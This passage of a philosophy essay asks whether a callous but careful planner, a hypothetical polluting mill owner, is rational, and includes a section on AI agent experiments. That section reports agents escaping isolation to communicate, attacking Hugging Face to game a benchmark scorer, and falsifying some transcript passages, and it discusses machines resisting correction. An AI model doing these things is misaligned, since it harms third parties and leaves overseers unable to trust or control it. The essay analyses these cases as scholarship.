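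A single patient can show that two abilities are separable. EVR could describe plans and foresee consequences but couldn't look after his own interests, so prudence takes more than those two skills. He also reasoned normally about moral dilemmas, so a person can give sensible answers about what people owe each other while managing his own affairs disastrously. The dilemmas were imaginary, so his answers are weaker evidence of how much he cared for the people around him.

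The mill owner example requires the opposite combination, prudence without concern for others. Litton (2008), in *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, doubts that anyone fits this description completely. He argues that the capacity to govern oneself rationally includes the capacity to understand moral considerations and act on them. Someone who can't grasp moral reasons should therefore have wider problems with reasoning, and Litton thinks research strongly suggests that psychopaths do.

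The research findings would be much the same if he were wrong. The checklist selects people who are both callous and impulsive, so finding both traits in psychopaths is little evidence about whether one leads to the other. Even a strong connection in the general population wouldn't prove that it holds in every case. The patient who collected 232 litres of water is weak evidence against the claim, since he exploited his neighbour with some skill, but nobody can tell from 40 turns of a game whether he could have run a mill.

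Litton's argument also concerns people who can't grasp moral reasons, and the mill owner may be able to grasp them. He knows why the town would object to his dye and could probably explain the objection himself. He gives the harm no weight, but that doesn't prove he can't. So even if Litton is right about every psychopath in prison, the argument may not apply to the mill owner.

A better test would follow people who are callous but not impulsive, and track how they manage their money, work and health over many years. It would have to recruit them from boardrooms and town councils as well as prisons. If they planned as well as anyone else, Litton could no longer say that indifference to others is a sign of poor reasoning in general. A critic of the mill owner could still say that these people reasoned badly about how much weight other people's suffering deserves.

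## Tests and incidents involving AI agents

Psychologists cannot easily separate callousness from recklessness in psychopaths. Researchers have more control over AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, such as by running programs or sending messages. Researchers can give one model a planning problem, test what it knows about its own situation, and have it share a fish stock with others. They can also repeat each test hundreds of times with one sentence of the instructions changed. They can therefore measure planning, awareness, coherence and regard for others separately in a single system. A model that did well on the first three but showed little regard for others might be a real example of an indifferent planner.

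So far, researchers have mostly run these tests on different models, so the results don't add up to a profile of any one system.

### Planning on paper and in action

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks described in plain English, such as stacking blocks, routing parcels, and finding suitable beds for hospital patients. A hidden formal description of each task determined which actions were possible and whether the goal had been reached. In one version, the model wrote out a complete plan. In the other, it acted step by step and could check the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt.

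The best model solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks on paper but only 16 by acting. Acting need not have been harder, since an agent can write out a plan first and then follow it. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The accountant with frontal brain damage also did better on paper than in practice, but he had trouble choosing, whereas these agents acted too readily on false beliefs about the current state of the task.

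The other ten tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues note that a rational agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is out of reach. An agent that never forms that belief has failed to understand its situation, but carrying on doesn't make it incoherent.

These results provide little evidence about the best current systems. The four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which were old by 2026, and the researchers deliberately chose models that had not been trained for long reasoning.

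Newer agents can handle much longer tasks, but it is hard to say how much longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted attempts with flagged behaviour as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A measure of planning skill can depend heavily on which ways of reaching a goal the testers accept.

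### Irrationality as lost utility

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure irrationality separately from bad values. They choose a utility function and compare a model's answers with those of a perfectly rational reasoner who has the same values:

gap = expected utility of the rational answers − expected utility of the model's answers

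A model that had terrible values but always found the best way to serve them would have a gap of zero. So would the mill owner, if utility meant profit. The measure therefore presupposes the instrumental view of rationality and can't be used to test that view.

Qian and He's measure also counts ignorance as irrationality. In mathematics and programming, it scores a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and it assumes a rational reasoner is always right, so the gap between a model and that reasoner is the model's error rate. The model Qwen2.5-72B had a gap of 0.042 on school-level word problems and 0.885 on recent competition problems. The newer GPT-5.5 had a gap of 0.431 on the competition problems. Qian and He conclude that reasoning becomes less rational as tasks get harder, but most people can't solve competition problems either and aren't considered irrational for it.

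Another of their results is better evidence of irrationality. They had models answer the same question several times and took the most common answer. On one set of mathematics problems, increasing the number of answers from 2 to 32 reduced the gap for the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 0.451 to 0.212. So the model often got a problem wrong even though the right answer was its most likely one. But as with the pauses in the psychopaths' card game, the researchers imposed the extra attempts, and the model may have had no way to choose them.

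Conversation has no answer key, so Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to stand in for the rational reasoner. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers to one set of requests against a reference answer, its gap from the rational reasoner was −0.002. With a different judge, it was 0.079. Taken literally, a negative gap would mean that the model was more rational than a perfectly rational reasoner, but −0.002 is well within the margin of error.

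*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines questionnaires, reasoning problems and games from six fields. A single score can depend on many disputed views about rationality. In a prisoner's dilemma with one round or a known number of rounds, a model scores points for cheating. If the game has no fixed end, it scores points for a good joint result, which usually means cooperating. Game theorists explain the difference by arguing that selfish players can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later, but only if no round is known to be the last.

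Most models scored below people in the first group of games, and nearly all scored above them in the second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first group was too complex for the models. A general habit of cooperating would help explain both results. Whether that habit is rational depends on what the models were trying to achieve. The prompts told them to maximise their own earnings, so a model that cooperated in a single round was either bad at following its instructions or giving weight to something other than its earnings.

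The benchmark also treats caution as rational, although expected utility theory does not require it. One questionnaire covers ethical as well as financial risks, so a model gets a higher rationality score for avoiding unethical conduct. A Humean would say that this measures the model's preferences rather than the quality of its reasoning.

### Knowing that it is a test

Awareness is uneven in these systems too. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compares 18 models with three groups of people on 15 cognitive functions. The models tended to do worse than people at self-awareness and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Some of these abilities didn't improve in step with the models' overall scores. A system can therefore know much more about the world than about itself, and the full claim requires situational awareness that includes both.

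A model may be able to tell that researchers are testing it, a form of self-knowledge that affects all the other results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability. If a model behaves considerately because it has detected a test, its behaviour shows little about what it would do elsewhere. James Blair had the same worry about prisoners who might have been trying to look reformed. Conversely, a model that takes a situation for a simulation may do something harmful because it has concluded that nobody will be hurt.

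### Five agents and a lake

Most tests of how models treat a shared resource derive from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In its fishery, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to a limit of 100 tons, and the game lasts at most 12 months.

If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100, and each agent has taken 120 tons after a year. If each takes 15 tons in the first month, only 25 are left, which grow to 50. If the agents then take all 50 in the second month, each ends up with 25 tons in total.

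According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the shared resource, and most of the others failed because they couldn't reason about the long-term consequences of their catches. Those models disregarded consequences that hurt themselves, or perhaps just miscalculated, so their failure isn't evidence about an agent that foresees the consequences and doesn't care.

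Better planning can be enough to keep agents from overfishing a lake. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), the prompt makes each of five agents work out how its role and task relate to those of the others before it decides. All five then choose to take 10 tons, though none had proposed it. The agent whose reasoning the paper prints wants to sustain the lake for long-term income, the same reason Clark's company would spare some of its whales.

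The usual GovSim scores don't show whether agents limit their catch out of prudence or kindness. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists these scores as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and overuse. Agents' behavior in the final month would be more informative, because an agent that cares only about its own catch has no reason to leave any fish in the lake at that point.

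*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version that could separate the two motives better. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and permanently drops out if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity shrinks from 100 to 56, so the agents can sustainably catch only 28 units a round, enough for four of them. Unless they have built up resources outside the lake, they must reduce what they need or lose an agent. An agent that gave up its place would get nothing from the fish it left behind, so its sacrifice would be harder to explain as prudence. The agent could still be imitating the many human stories about noble sacrifice.

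### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

A selfish agent that thinks ahead has reason to limit its catch in the fishery, but to contribute nothing in a public-goods game. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven agents play such a game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven shared one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in, though the group as a whole gained.

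Each round, the agents also chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and fine one another. The agents couldn't talk to one another, although talking had helped human groups most in Ostrom's experiments. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed, including a further 20 tokens for rewards and fines.

| | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
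|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models are conventional, and the rest were trained to reason at length before answering. Every reasoning model contributed less on average than every conventional one. People contributed 18.3 tokens in the experiment on which the researchers based their game.

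The average contribution of o3-mini rose with the amount of reasoning, so more reasoning doesn't always mean less cooperation. At the highest reasoning setting, though, the average varied widely, and the agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed, presumably because they fined one another so much. The models trained to reason also differ from the others in more than that training, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference in cooperation.

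*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to showing this, because it varies the reasoning of a single model. GPT-4o played one round of a public-goods game in groups of four, with 100 trials for each condition. It cooperated much less when the researchers had it reason step by step, and cooperation fell further as the number of steps increased. Asking it to reconsider its decision also made it less cooperative.

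The results from the fishery and the public-goods game are consistent if reasoning makes a model better at pursuing its own score without changing how much it cares about the others. Such a model would spare fish that it can catch later and keep tokens that it would otherwise give away. This is some evidence that, as the orthogonality thesis suggests, skill at planning doesn't by itself make a model care about others. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later reasoning models may behave differently.

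The agents' goal is also uncertain. Piedrahita and colleagues did not suggest a goal in their prompts, so the aim of maximising their own tokens came from the models. But that goal is an obvious one in a game that counts tokens, and the models may not pursue a similar goal outside the game.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 agents in more lifelike situations where nobody asks for anything harmful. In one, a hospital is overwhelmed, a doctor is waiting for summaries of patients' records, and another ambulance is on its way. The risky choice is to send the records to an outside service that will process them faster. Chen and colleagues found that harmful choices of this general sort were common across models. The rates depended strongly on the persona the prompt gave the agent and on whether the prompt presented the situation as real.

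An agent that sends the patients' records has neglected their privacy, but it may have done so to get them treated sooner. In that case, it has weighed two of their interests badly, which is different from giving their interests no weight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The nearest thing to an indifferent planner outside a game appeared in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. In METR's report on the incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

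Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's designers hadn't intended. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The agents' planning was far better than anything in the tests with GPT-4o. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, others divided them further, and together they achieved what none could have done alone. Some risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group. This looks like the shared planning that Bratman describes, done at an outsider's expense, as when the mill owner and his lawyer work together.

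Ignorant disregard doesn't explain the attack well. Wijk and colleagues say that agents joined although they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks, and that one agent refused to take part, describing another's actions as malicious. But an agent can know that an action is out of bounds without knowing whom it will hurt. Some agents may have had little idea how the attack would harm the people at Hugging Face, or may have taken the company for part of the exercise.

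The agents wasted effort on the attack because they held a false belief about the scorer. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the answers that the test asked for, but they didn't rely on it because they thought the scorer would also check how they had got the answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. If they had been right about the scorer, ignoring Hugging Face's interests might have served them perfectly well, so the wasted effort doesn't show that this disregard was self-defeating.

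The remaining possibility, the mill owner's kind of disregard, may be the best description of many of the 700, but the record isn't enough to establish it. An agent that cared a little about Hugging Face and a great deal about its own score would have joined the attack too. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the agents would have stopped if the harm had been much greater. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

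The record is also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small passages. Even a genuine transcript may not reveal why an agent acted, because a model's stated reasons need not reflect the process that produced its answer, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out.

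### Whether the agents have ends of their own

An indifferent planner must have goals, since being indifferent means pursuing them even when that harms other people. People disagree about whether these agents have any. A commenter on a Planned Obsolescence blog post about the incident suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. On this view, the agents supplied only the means to a goal that came from OpenAI.

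Even if that is right, the agents could still plan well or badly, as Millgram's battalion commander can when he carries out other people's orders. In July they also met Carlsmith's standard for a planner, whether or not they wanted anything the way people do.

Personas raise a more serious difficulty. If a new description in the prompt changes what a model is willing to do to other people, the model may have no stable goals, only those that go with the role it is playing. It could then be coherent within each role but not across roles, or there might be no single agent whose coherence we could assess, a doubt we would not have about a person who changed in the same way.

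The commander can also ask whether an order is worth obeying. The agent that refused to join the attack may have done something similar, or its refusal may have been chance variation in the model's output. Researchers could find out whether it was responding to reasons by putting it in the same position many times and varying the reasons for and against taking part.

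## Fuller accounts: judging one's own ends

A commander can plan without asking whether his orders are worth obeying. Nobody gives the mill owner orders, but he could ask whether his own wish for profit is worth acting on. Several philosophers think that a rational agent must be able to ask such questions, and some think he must also answer them correctly. The second demand is harder to defend, because the mill owner might ask sincerely and decide that he has been right to ignore the wells.

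### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness in Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC). Cleverness is the ability to find and do whatever will achieve one's aim. Aristotle praises it when the aim is noble, but when the aim is bad he calls it "mere smartness" or, in another translation, "ruthless". Practical wisdom includes cleverness but also needs a good aim, which comes from virtue, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. Being fully good also requires practical wisdom. Aristotle compares a well-meaning person who lacks it to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly.

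One of Aristotle's arguments starts from what people mean by deliberating well. A clever bad man who works out how to get what he wants, and gets it, has in a sense deliberated correctly, but he has got "a great evil". People think of deliberating well as a good thing, so Aristotle reserves the name for deliberation that tends to attain what is good. He also excludes reasoning that reaches the right action by a false step, and deliberation that takes too long, as when the accountant with brain damage spent hours choosing a restaurant.

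Aristotle also argues that practical reasoning starts from a premise about what is best. An engineer can do every calculation correctly and still design a bridge that collapses if she starts with the wrong figure for the weight of a lorry. The mill owner's plan starts from the premise that his profits matter and the wells do not, and planning carefully for floods and lawyers won't correct it. Aristotle thinks that wicked people are deceived about these starting points because of their wickedness, so a bad man doesn't notice that his premise is false.

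Kant writes in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the rules a physician follows to cure a patient and the rules a poisoner follows to kill a victim are equally good in so far as each set achieves its end. He adds that because parents don't know what ends their children will have, they teach them skills for many ends, but usually neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

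If practical rationality includes practical wisdom, the mill owner is not fully rational and the full claim is false. He is right about his circumstances, himself and the effects of his dye. If he is wrong about anything, it is about what is worth pursuing. A defender of the claim might reply that wickedness has deceived him about this, so he lacks awareness and is no counterexample. But that stretches "awareness" to include being right about what is worth pursuing, and the full claim would then be useless to anyone who wanted to defend him.

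The weak point in Aristotle's account is his claim that the right starting point is evident only to a good person. When the mill owner says he sees no reason to spare the wells, Aristotle can answer that a bad man wouldn't see one. The mill owner can reply that kind people see reasons that aren't there, because their parents taught them to. Aristotle offers no independent test to settle the disagreement, as a tuning fork would settle whether a piano is in tune. He could insist that the mill owner has got a great evil for himself. But the mill owner dies rich and contented, so this is true only if a callous life is bad for the person who lives it, whether or not he minds.

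### The wanton

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposes a condition that doesn't depend on which ends are good. He starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. He imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. If he wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

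Frankfurt's word for an agent with no second-order volitions is a "wanton". He illustrates the idea with three addicts, all of whom always give in to the drug:

- The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. He wants his desire to abstain to win, and it never does.
- The wanton addict may also have both desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would try to revive it.

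Frankfurt says that a wanton may have rational faculties of a high order and may deliberate about how to get what he wants. A wanton could also have excellent situational awareness, and know about his own cravings the way he knows his height.

In 1971 Frankfurt described such a creature as a rational agent, though not a person. But in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, lectures he gave in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) argues that a creature unable to step back from its desires would have no practical reason at all. An insect dodging a hand behaves intelligently, because it keeps adjusting its escape to the hand's movements, but it isn't rational.

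Frankfurt argues that reasons for action depend on goals, and that having a goal takes more than having a desire. He imagines a loving father who is horrified by a sudden desire to kill his son. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, but Frankfurt thinks this gives him no reason to fire, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. The father still has to accept or reject the desire, and killing his son would be one of his goals only if he accepted it. A wanton never accepts or rejects his desires, so on this view he has no goals and therefore no reasons for action.

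This challenges the capacity claim, since a wanton could plan and be aware of his situation. But Frankfurt's later view seems too strong. Suppose the wanton addict spends a week arranging to meet a dealer, notices at the door that he has left his money upstairs, and can't be bothered to fetch it. We can criticise him for bungling his plan without asking what he thinks of his craving. We can't criticise him for judging badly whether to pursue the drug, though, because he has made no judgement about it. So planning and awareness may be enough to make an agent rational or irrational about means, but not about ends.

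A wanton would also find long plans difficult. Every February the mill owner has to pay his lawyer, when he might rather spend the money on a holiday. A wanton would keep paying only as long as his desire for profit happened to remain his strongest. That could last for decades, so long-term planning doesn't strictly require second-order volitions, but anyone whose moods vary would probably need them.

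The mill owner is not a wanton if we fill in his story in a natural way. Suppose he sometimes pities a child he sees drinking from a well, but is determined never to let this feeling affect his business. He then resembles the willing addict, because he wants to be moved by greed and he is. Frankfurt notes that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and on any grounds. By this standard, the mill owner's rejection of his pity helps to make him a person.

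The usual objection is that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should have authority over the others. If people need a view about which of their desires should move them, they may also need a view about that view, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment ends the series. A man who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on his work has already decided that no further question about this remains. This plausibly describes how people stop asking, but a wholehearted commitment can still be mistaken.

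Gary Watson, another American philosopher, replaced the ranking of desires with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it, which means thinking it good. In *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975), a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small good outweighed by the trouble it would cause.

Watson uses decision theory to contrast two views of reason. Followers of Hume think reason only does the calculation, while Plato thinks it also sets the values that go into it. If Plato was right, the mill owner could calculate correctly and still reason badly, because he gave the wells a value of zero. But Watson's distinction doesn't show that this value is wrong. It requires only that a person think what he pursues is good, and the mill owner does think his profits are good.

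### Standards for one's own desires

Jeanette Kennett, who argued that psychopaths are at best rational in the short term, proposes a criterion for rational agency, which Wonderly quotes. An agent can fail it in three ways. He may be unable to ask whether his desires give him reasons to act. He may be able to ask, but have desires that never respond to the answer. Or he may reach a conclusion but lack the planning and self-control to follow it.

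Kennett's case rests partly on research on children, who typically begin to reflect on their desires and control themselves at about the age when they learn to tell moral rules from conventions. This suggests to her that these abilities are connected, but the evidence is fairly weak because children also develop unrelated abilities at that age. Her criterion is more persuasive as a description of something adults value in themselves. Someone who could never ask whether a craving was worth satisfying would lack an important kind of control over his life, even if he satisfied it efficiently.

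The mill owner has this kind of control. Suppose he once wanted a racehorse, asked himself whether he had any good reason to own one, and decided that he wanted it only out of vanity. He soon stopped wanting it and spent the money on a new loom. He can also ask whether he has good reason to want profit, and when he does, he concludes that he has.

Wonderly mentions two objections to Kennett. Philosophers who equate rationality with coherence will deny that an unreflective person is irrational. Others may say that he just leaves one of his rational capacities unused. The second objection applies to people who don't bother to reflect, but Kennett is describing people who can't. Her criterion is best understood as an answer to the capacity claim. Like an insect, an agent that could never question its ends wouldn't be making a mistake by not questioning them.

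Watson (2013), in *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits*, develops a similar idea to explain why psychopaths seem as careless of themselves as of other people. He hypothesises that they can't step back from their own impulses and assess them critically. Wonderly reports that he describes this as an inability to value, where valuing includes having standards for one's actions, intentions and desires, and using them to criticise and correct oneself.

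A gambler who thinks that nobody should bet the rent has a standard of this sort. When he feels like betting the rent, he can see that something is wrong with the urge, even if he gives in to it. Without any standards, he would only have stronger and weaker urges. His own old age or his children's hunger could count against what he wanted at that moment only by causing another urge. This would explain how imprudence and callousness could both come from a lack of standards.

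The mill owner has plenty of standards. If he forgot to renew his lawyer's retainer, he would call himself a fool and start keeping a diary. So Watson's hypothesis doesn't imply anything is wrong with him. It explains why someone with no standards would neglect himself and others, but not why someone with standards of prudence must also have standards of decency.

There is some reason to think that people can value themselves without being able to value others. Wonderly points out that narcissists seem to do this. She also asks why psychopaths' moral deficits seem so much more severe than their other failures of reasoning, if the two normally go together. Watson could answer that the same inability harms a psychopath's moral conduct more than his pursuit of his own interests, because his strong appetites often happen to serve those interests but seldom serve anyone else's. That would explain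 the difference in psychopaths, but it gives no reason to expect a careful narcissist to be irrational.

Antony Duff requires a person to understand at least some values from the inside, and to be able to discuss them, extend them to new cases and criticise how people apply them. These values need not be moral. A mill owner who loved the craft of dyeing and could argue about whether a new red was vulgar would meet this condition even while polluting the river with dye.

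### Receptivity and reactivity

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of reasons-responsiveness in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. The book is about moral responsibility rather than rationality, but it divides reasons-responsiveness into two parts, and the distinction is useful here. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to act on them. A smoker who knows she has excellent reasons to stop, but lights another cigarette, has recognised the reasons but has not reacted to them.

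The mill owner meets the weak version because it requires only one sufficient reason that he would recognise and act on, such as a better lawyer for the town. So does a mill owner who would stop if he expected a fine of exactly £1,700, but not if he expected £1,600 or £5,000, even though he clearly doesn't understand what a fine is. Fischer and Ravizza therefore prefer a moderate version, which requires regular receptivity. The reasons that a person would recognise in various situations have to form a pattern that other people can understand and that has some basis in reality, and some of them have to be moral reasons. The requirement for reactivity remains weak, so a person need only act on a sufficient reason in one possible situation.

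They require only weak reactivity because they think that someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man with agoraphobia who hasn't left his house for years. He wouldn't go next door for his daughter's wedding, but he would run outside if the house were on fire. That doesn't mean he could have gone to the wedding. Likewise, even if the mill owner would stop for a good lawyer, that doesn't prove he could stop for the sake of the fish.

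His receptivity to threats is highly regular, since he treats his waste whenever a lawsuit becomes likely enough. Whether he meets the moderate condition depends on how he responds to moral reasons. If he would stop his looms for a child who fell into the machinery, and would think the child's life reason enough, then he recognises some moral reasons and meets the condition, even though he ignores the wells. Someone who can respond to reasons may still miss an important one, just as someone with good eyesight may miss a road sign.

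If the mill owner never recognised a moral reason in any situation, he would fail the condition. That is awkward for his critics, because Fischer and Ravizza would then excuse him from moral responsibility, and he would escape blame by being more thoroughly indifferent. T. M. Scanlon disagrees. As Wonderly explains, he thinks that a rational creature is open to moral criticism if it can understand that an action will injure others and can judge that this is no reason against it. Matthew Talbert takes the same view of psychopaths. The mill owner fits Scanlon's description well, and it seems right that we can blame him. But Scanlon uses "irrational" only for incoherence, so he would not call the mill owner irrational.

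Sekatskaya argues that current language models already show some responsiveness to reasons. Their developers tell them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for a person whose friend asks for an opinion of his mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles how much of the truth to include, so a model has to weigh the aims in each case. Sekatskaya asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons shouldn't respond to its own. Perhaps it can, but a tactful review shows only that it can balance aims that someone else gave it, which it could do without asking whether those aims deserve any weight.

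### Machines that ask what is worth doing

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) want designers to build machines that judge their own ends. They begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticises the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then his food turned to gold too. People can easily make the same kind of mistake when they give machines objectives. Russell proposes that a machine should instead try to achieve whatever people want, while remaining uncertain what that is. The machine will then have a reason to ask people before it acts, and to let them switch it off.

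Wright and Sparks consider this an improvement, but they object that people can want things that aren't worth wanting, as Russell himself recognises. Suppose Talia buys a robot to count the blades of grass in her garden. A robot of Russell's kind would check whether she really wanted this, and count them once it was sure. Wright and Sparks say that a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent, even if people want those ends. They think a machine should respond to the reasons for and against having an end. They don't ask for autonomy in Kant's sense, since machines may never have the freedom this requires.

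Someone who uses "intelligence" as Bostrom does, for skill at prediction and planning, will reject that conclusion. This is mostly a dispute about a word. Wright and Sparks could drop the word and say that the robot is clever but not practically wise.

A more serious worry is that the machine may judge badly. Russell's robot lets Talia switch it off because she probably knows better than it does what she wants, but she may not know better what is worth doing. If the robot became confident in its own opinion about that, it would have less reason to defer to her, and its opinion might be terrible. Wright and Sparks anticipate this worry, arguing that uncertainty about ends fits naturally into a machine that reflects on reasons, whereas it plays an ad hoc role in Russell's account. But reflection makes some people more certain. On the other hand, a machine that cared only about its owner's wishes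 would help the mill owner time his discharges to the floods. Designers may have to choose between a machine that serves bad ends and one that might resist correction.

Wright and Sparks also go from saying that a machine should reflect on and respond to reasons to saying that it should do what there is good reason to do. A machine might do the first but not the second if it considered the matter carefully and concluded that rivers don't count.

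### The planner who approves of himself

Suppose the mill owner takes a month away from work to think about what he has done. He rereads the chemist's report and talks to a doctor who has treated people for drinking bad water. He imagines as vividly as he can what it is like to be one of those patients. He asks whether he would think less of a rival who did the same, and finds that he wouldn't. He decides that other people's wells give him no reason to do anything, and that his moments of pity are a weakness. Nobody has shown him a mistake, though he would change his mind if someone did.

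| Condition | Does he meet it? |
|---|---|
| He cares which of his desires move him | Yes |
| He can ask whether his desires give him reasons, and follow the answer | Yes |
| He has standards by which he corrects himself | Yes |
| He is weakly responsive to reasons | Yes |
| He is moderately responsive to reasons | Yes, if he recognises some moral reasons elsewhere |
| He responds correctly to reasons for and against having an end | No, if the harm to the wells gives him a reason to stop |
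| He has practical wisdom | No, if his end is a bad one |

A critic could say that the mill owner can't have reflected properly. If "properly" means with enough time, the relevant facts, a vivid imagination and no contradictions, he may have done so. Reflecting this way does change people's minds, and a man who refused to meet the doctor would probably be hiding something from himself, but it doesn't guarantee any particular conclusion. If the critic counts reflection as proper only when it reaches the right answer, the critic is assuming that there is a right answer and that the mill owner has missed it.

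Frankfurt's 2004 lectures suggest a way to criticise some people's ends without claiming that anything is worth pursuing in itself. He agrees with Hume that a man could prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger without contradicting himself or making any mistake of inference. But we would call this man crazy, and Frankfurt thinks we would mean it literally. The man is "volitionally irrational", because he is willing to make a choice that we could not bring ourselves to make under any circumstances.

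On this view, if a man had to weigh carefully whether to destroy the world to save his finger, that would show that something was wrong with him, even if he decided against it. So rationality sometimes requires a person not to treat a question as open, which none of the conditions about reflection would lead one to expect.

In Frankfurt's view, practical reason rests on what people can't help caring about. He does not believe that the world is important independently of anyone's will. Nearly everyone cares about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury and chronic suffering, having some contact with other people, and not being endlessly bored. We couldn't make sense of somebody who loved death or misery for its own sake.

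The mill owner cares about everything on that list. He wants to be alive, well and occupied, and he enjoys dinner with his lawyer. His choice isn't unthinkable for human beings either, since many people have polluted rivers for money. He might be irrational by Frankfurt's standard if he would poison every river on Earth to save a penny, but he is ruining one river to keep a tenth of his profits.

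The standard also depends on who "we" are. Frankfurt says the man with the finger is irrational because the importance he gives the two outcomes is out of all proportion to how much we care about them, and not merely because his preferences are very different from ours. But if nothing is important in itself, it is hard to see how this disproportion is more than a very large difference between him and us. Creatures with a different nature might find our attachment to life equally mad, and Frankfurt has no neutral standard for showing that they are wrong.

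Frankfurt does allow that people can be mistaken about their ends, because two things they love may conflict or because they may misunderstand what they love or themselves. The mill owner could discover that he wanted to be rich mainly so that the town would admire him, and then he should stop poisoning it. If he discovers nothing like that, Frankfurt thinks there is "nothing else to get right", and that the mill owner and the people downstream may have to keep apart or fight, though neither side is irrational. Anyone who says the mill owner is still making a mistake has to hold that the people's illness, or the death of the fish, gives him a reason to stop even though nothing he cares about does.

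## Fuller accounts: taking other people and the natural world into account

If someone handed the mill owner a glass of water from a well downstream, he would pour it away and say he had an excellent reason, because it would make him ill. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard argue that anyone who counts his own illness as a reason must count other people's illness as a reason too. If they are right, the mill owner has a reason to stop dumping whether or not he cares about the town, and he is inconsistent if he denies it.

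### From one person's reasons to another's

Nagel gave his version of the argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), and Korsgaard gave hers in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). They differ in detail, but applied to the wells, both go roughly like this:

1. The mill owner thinks that the harm bad water would do him gives him a reason to avoid it.
2. He can't think this just because he is one particular man and not another. It must be because of something about him, such as that he can suffer and has plans that illness would ruin.
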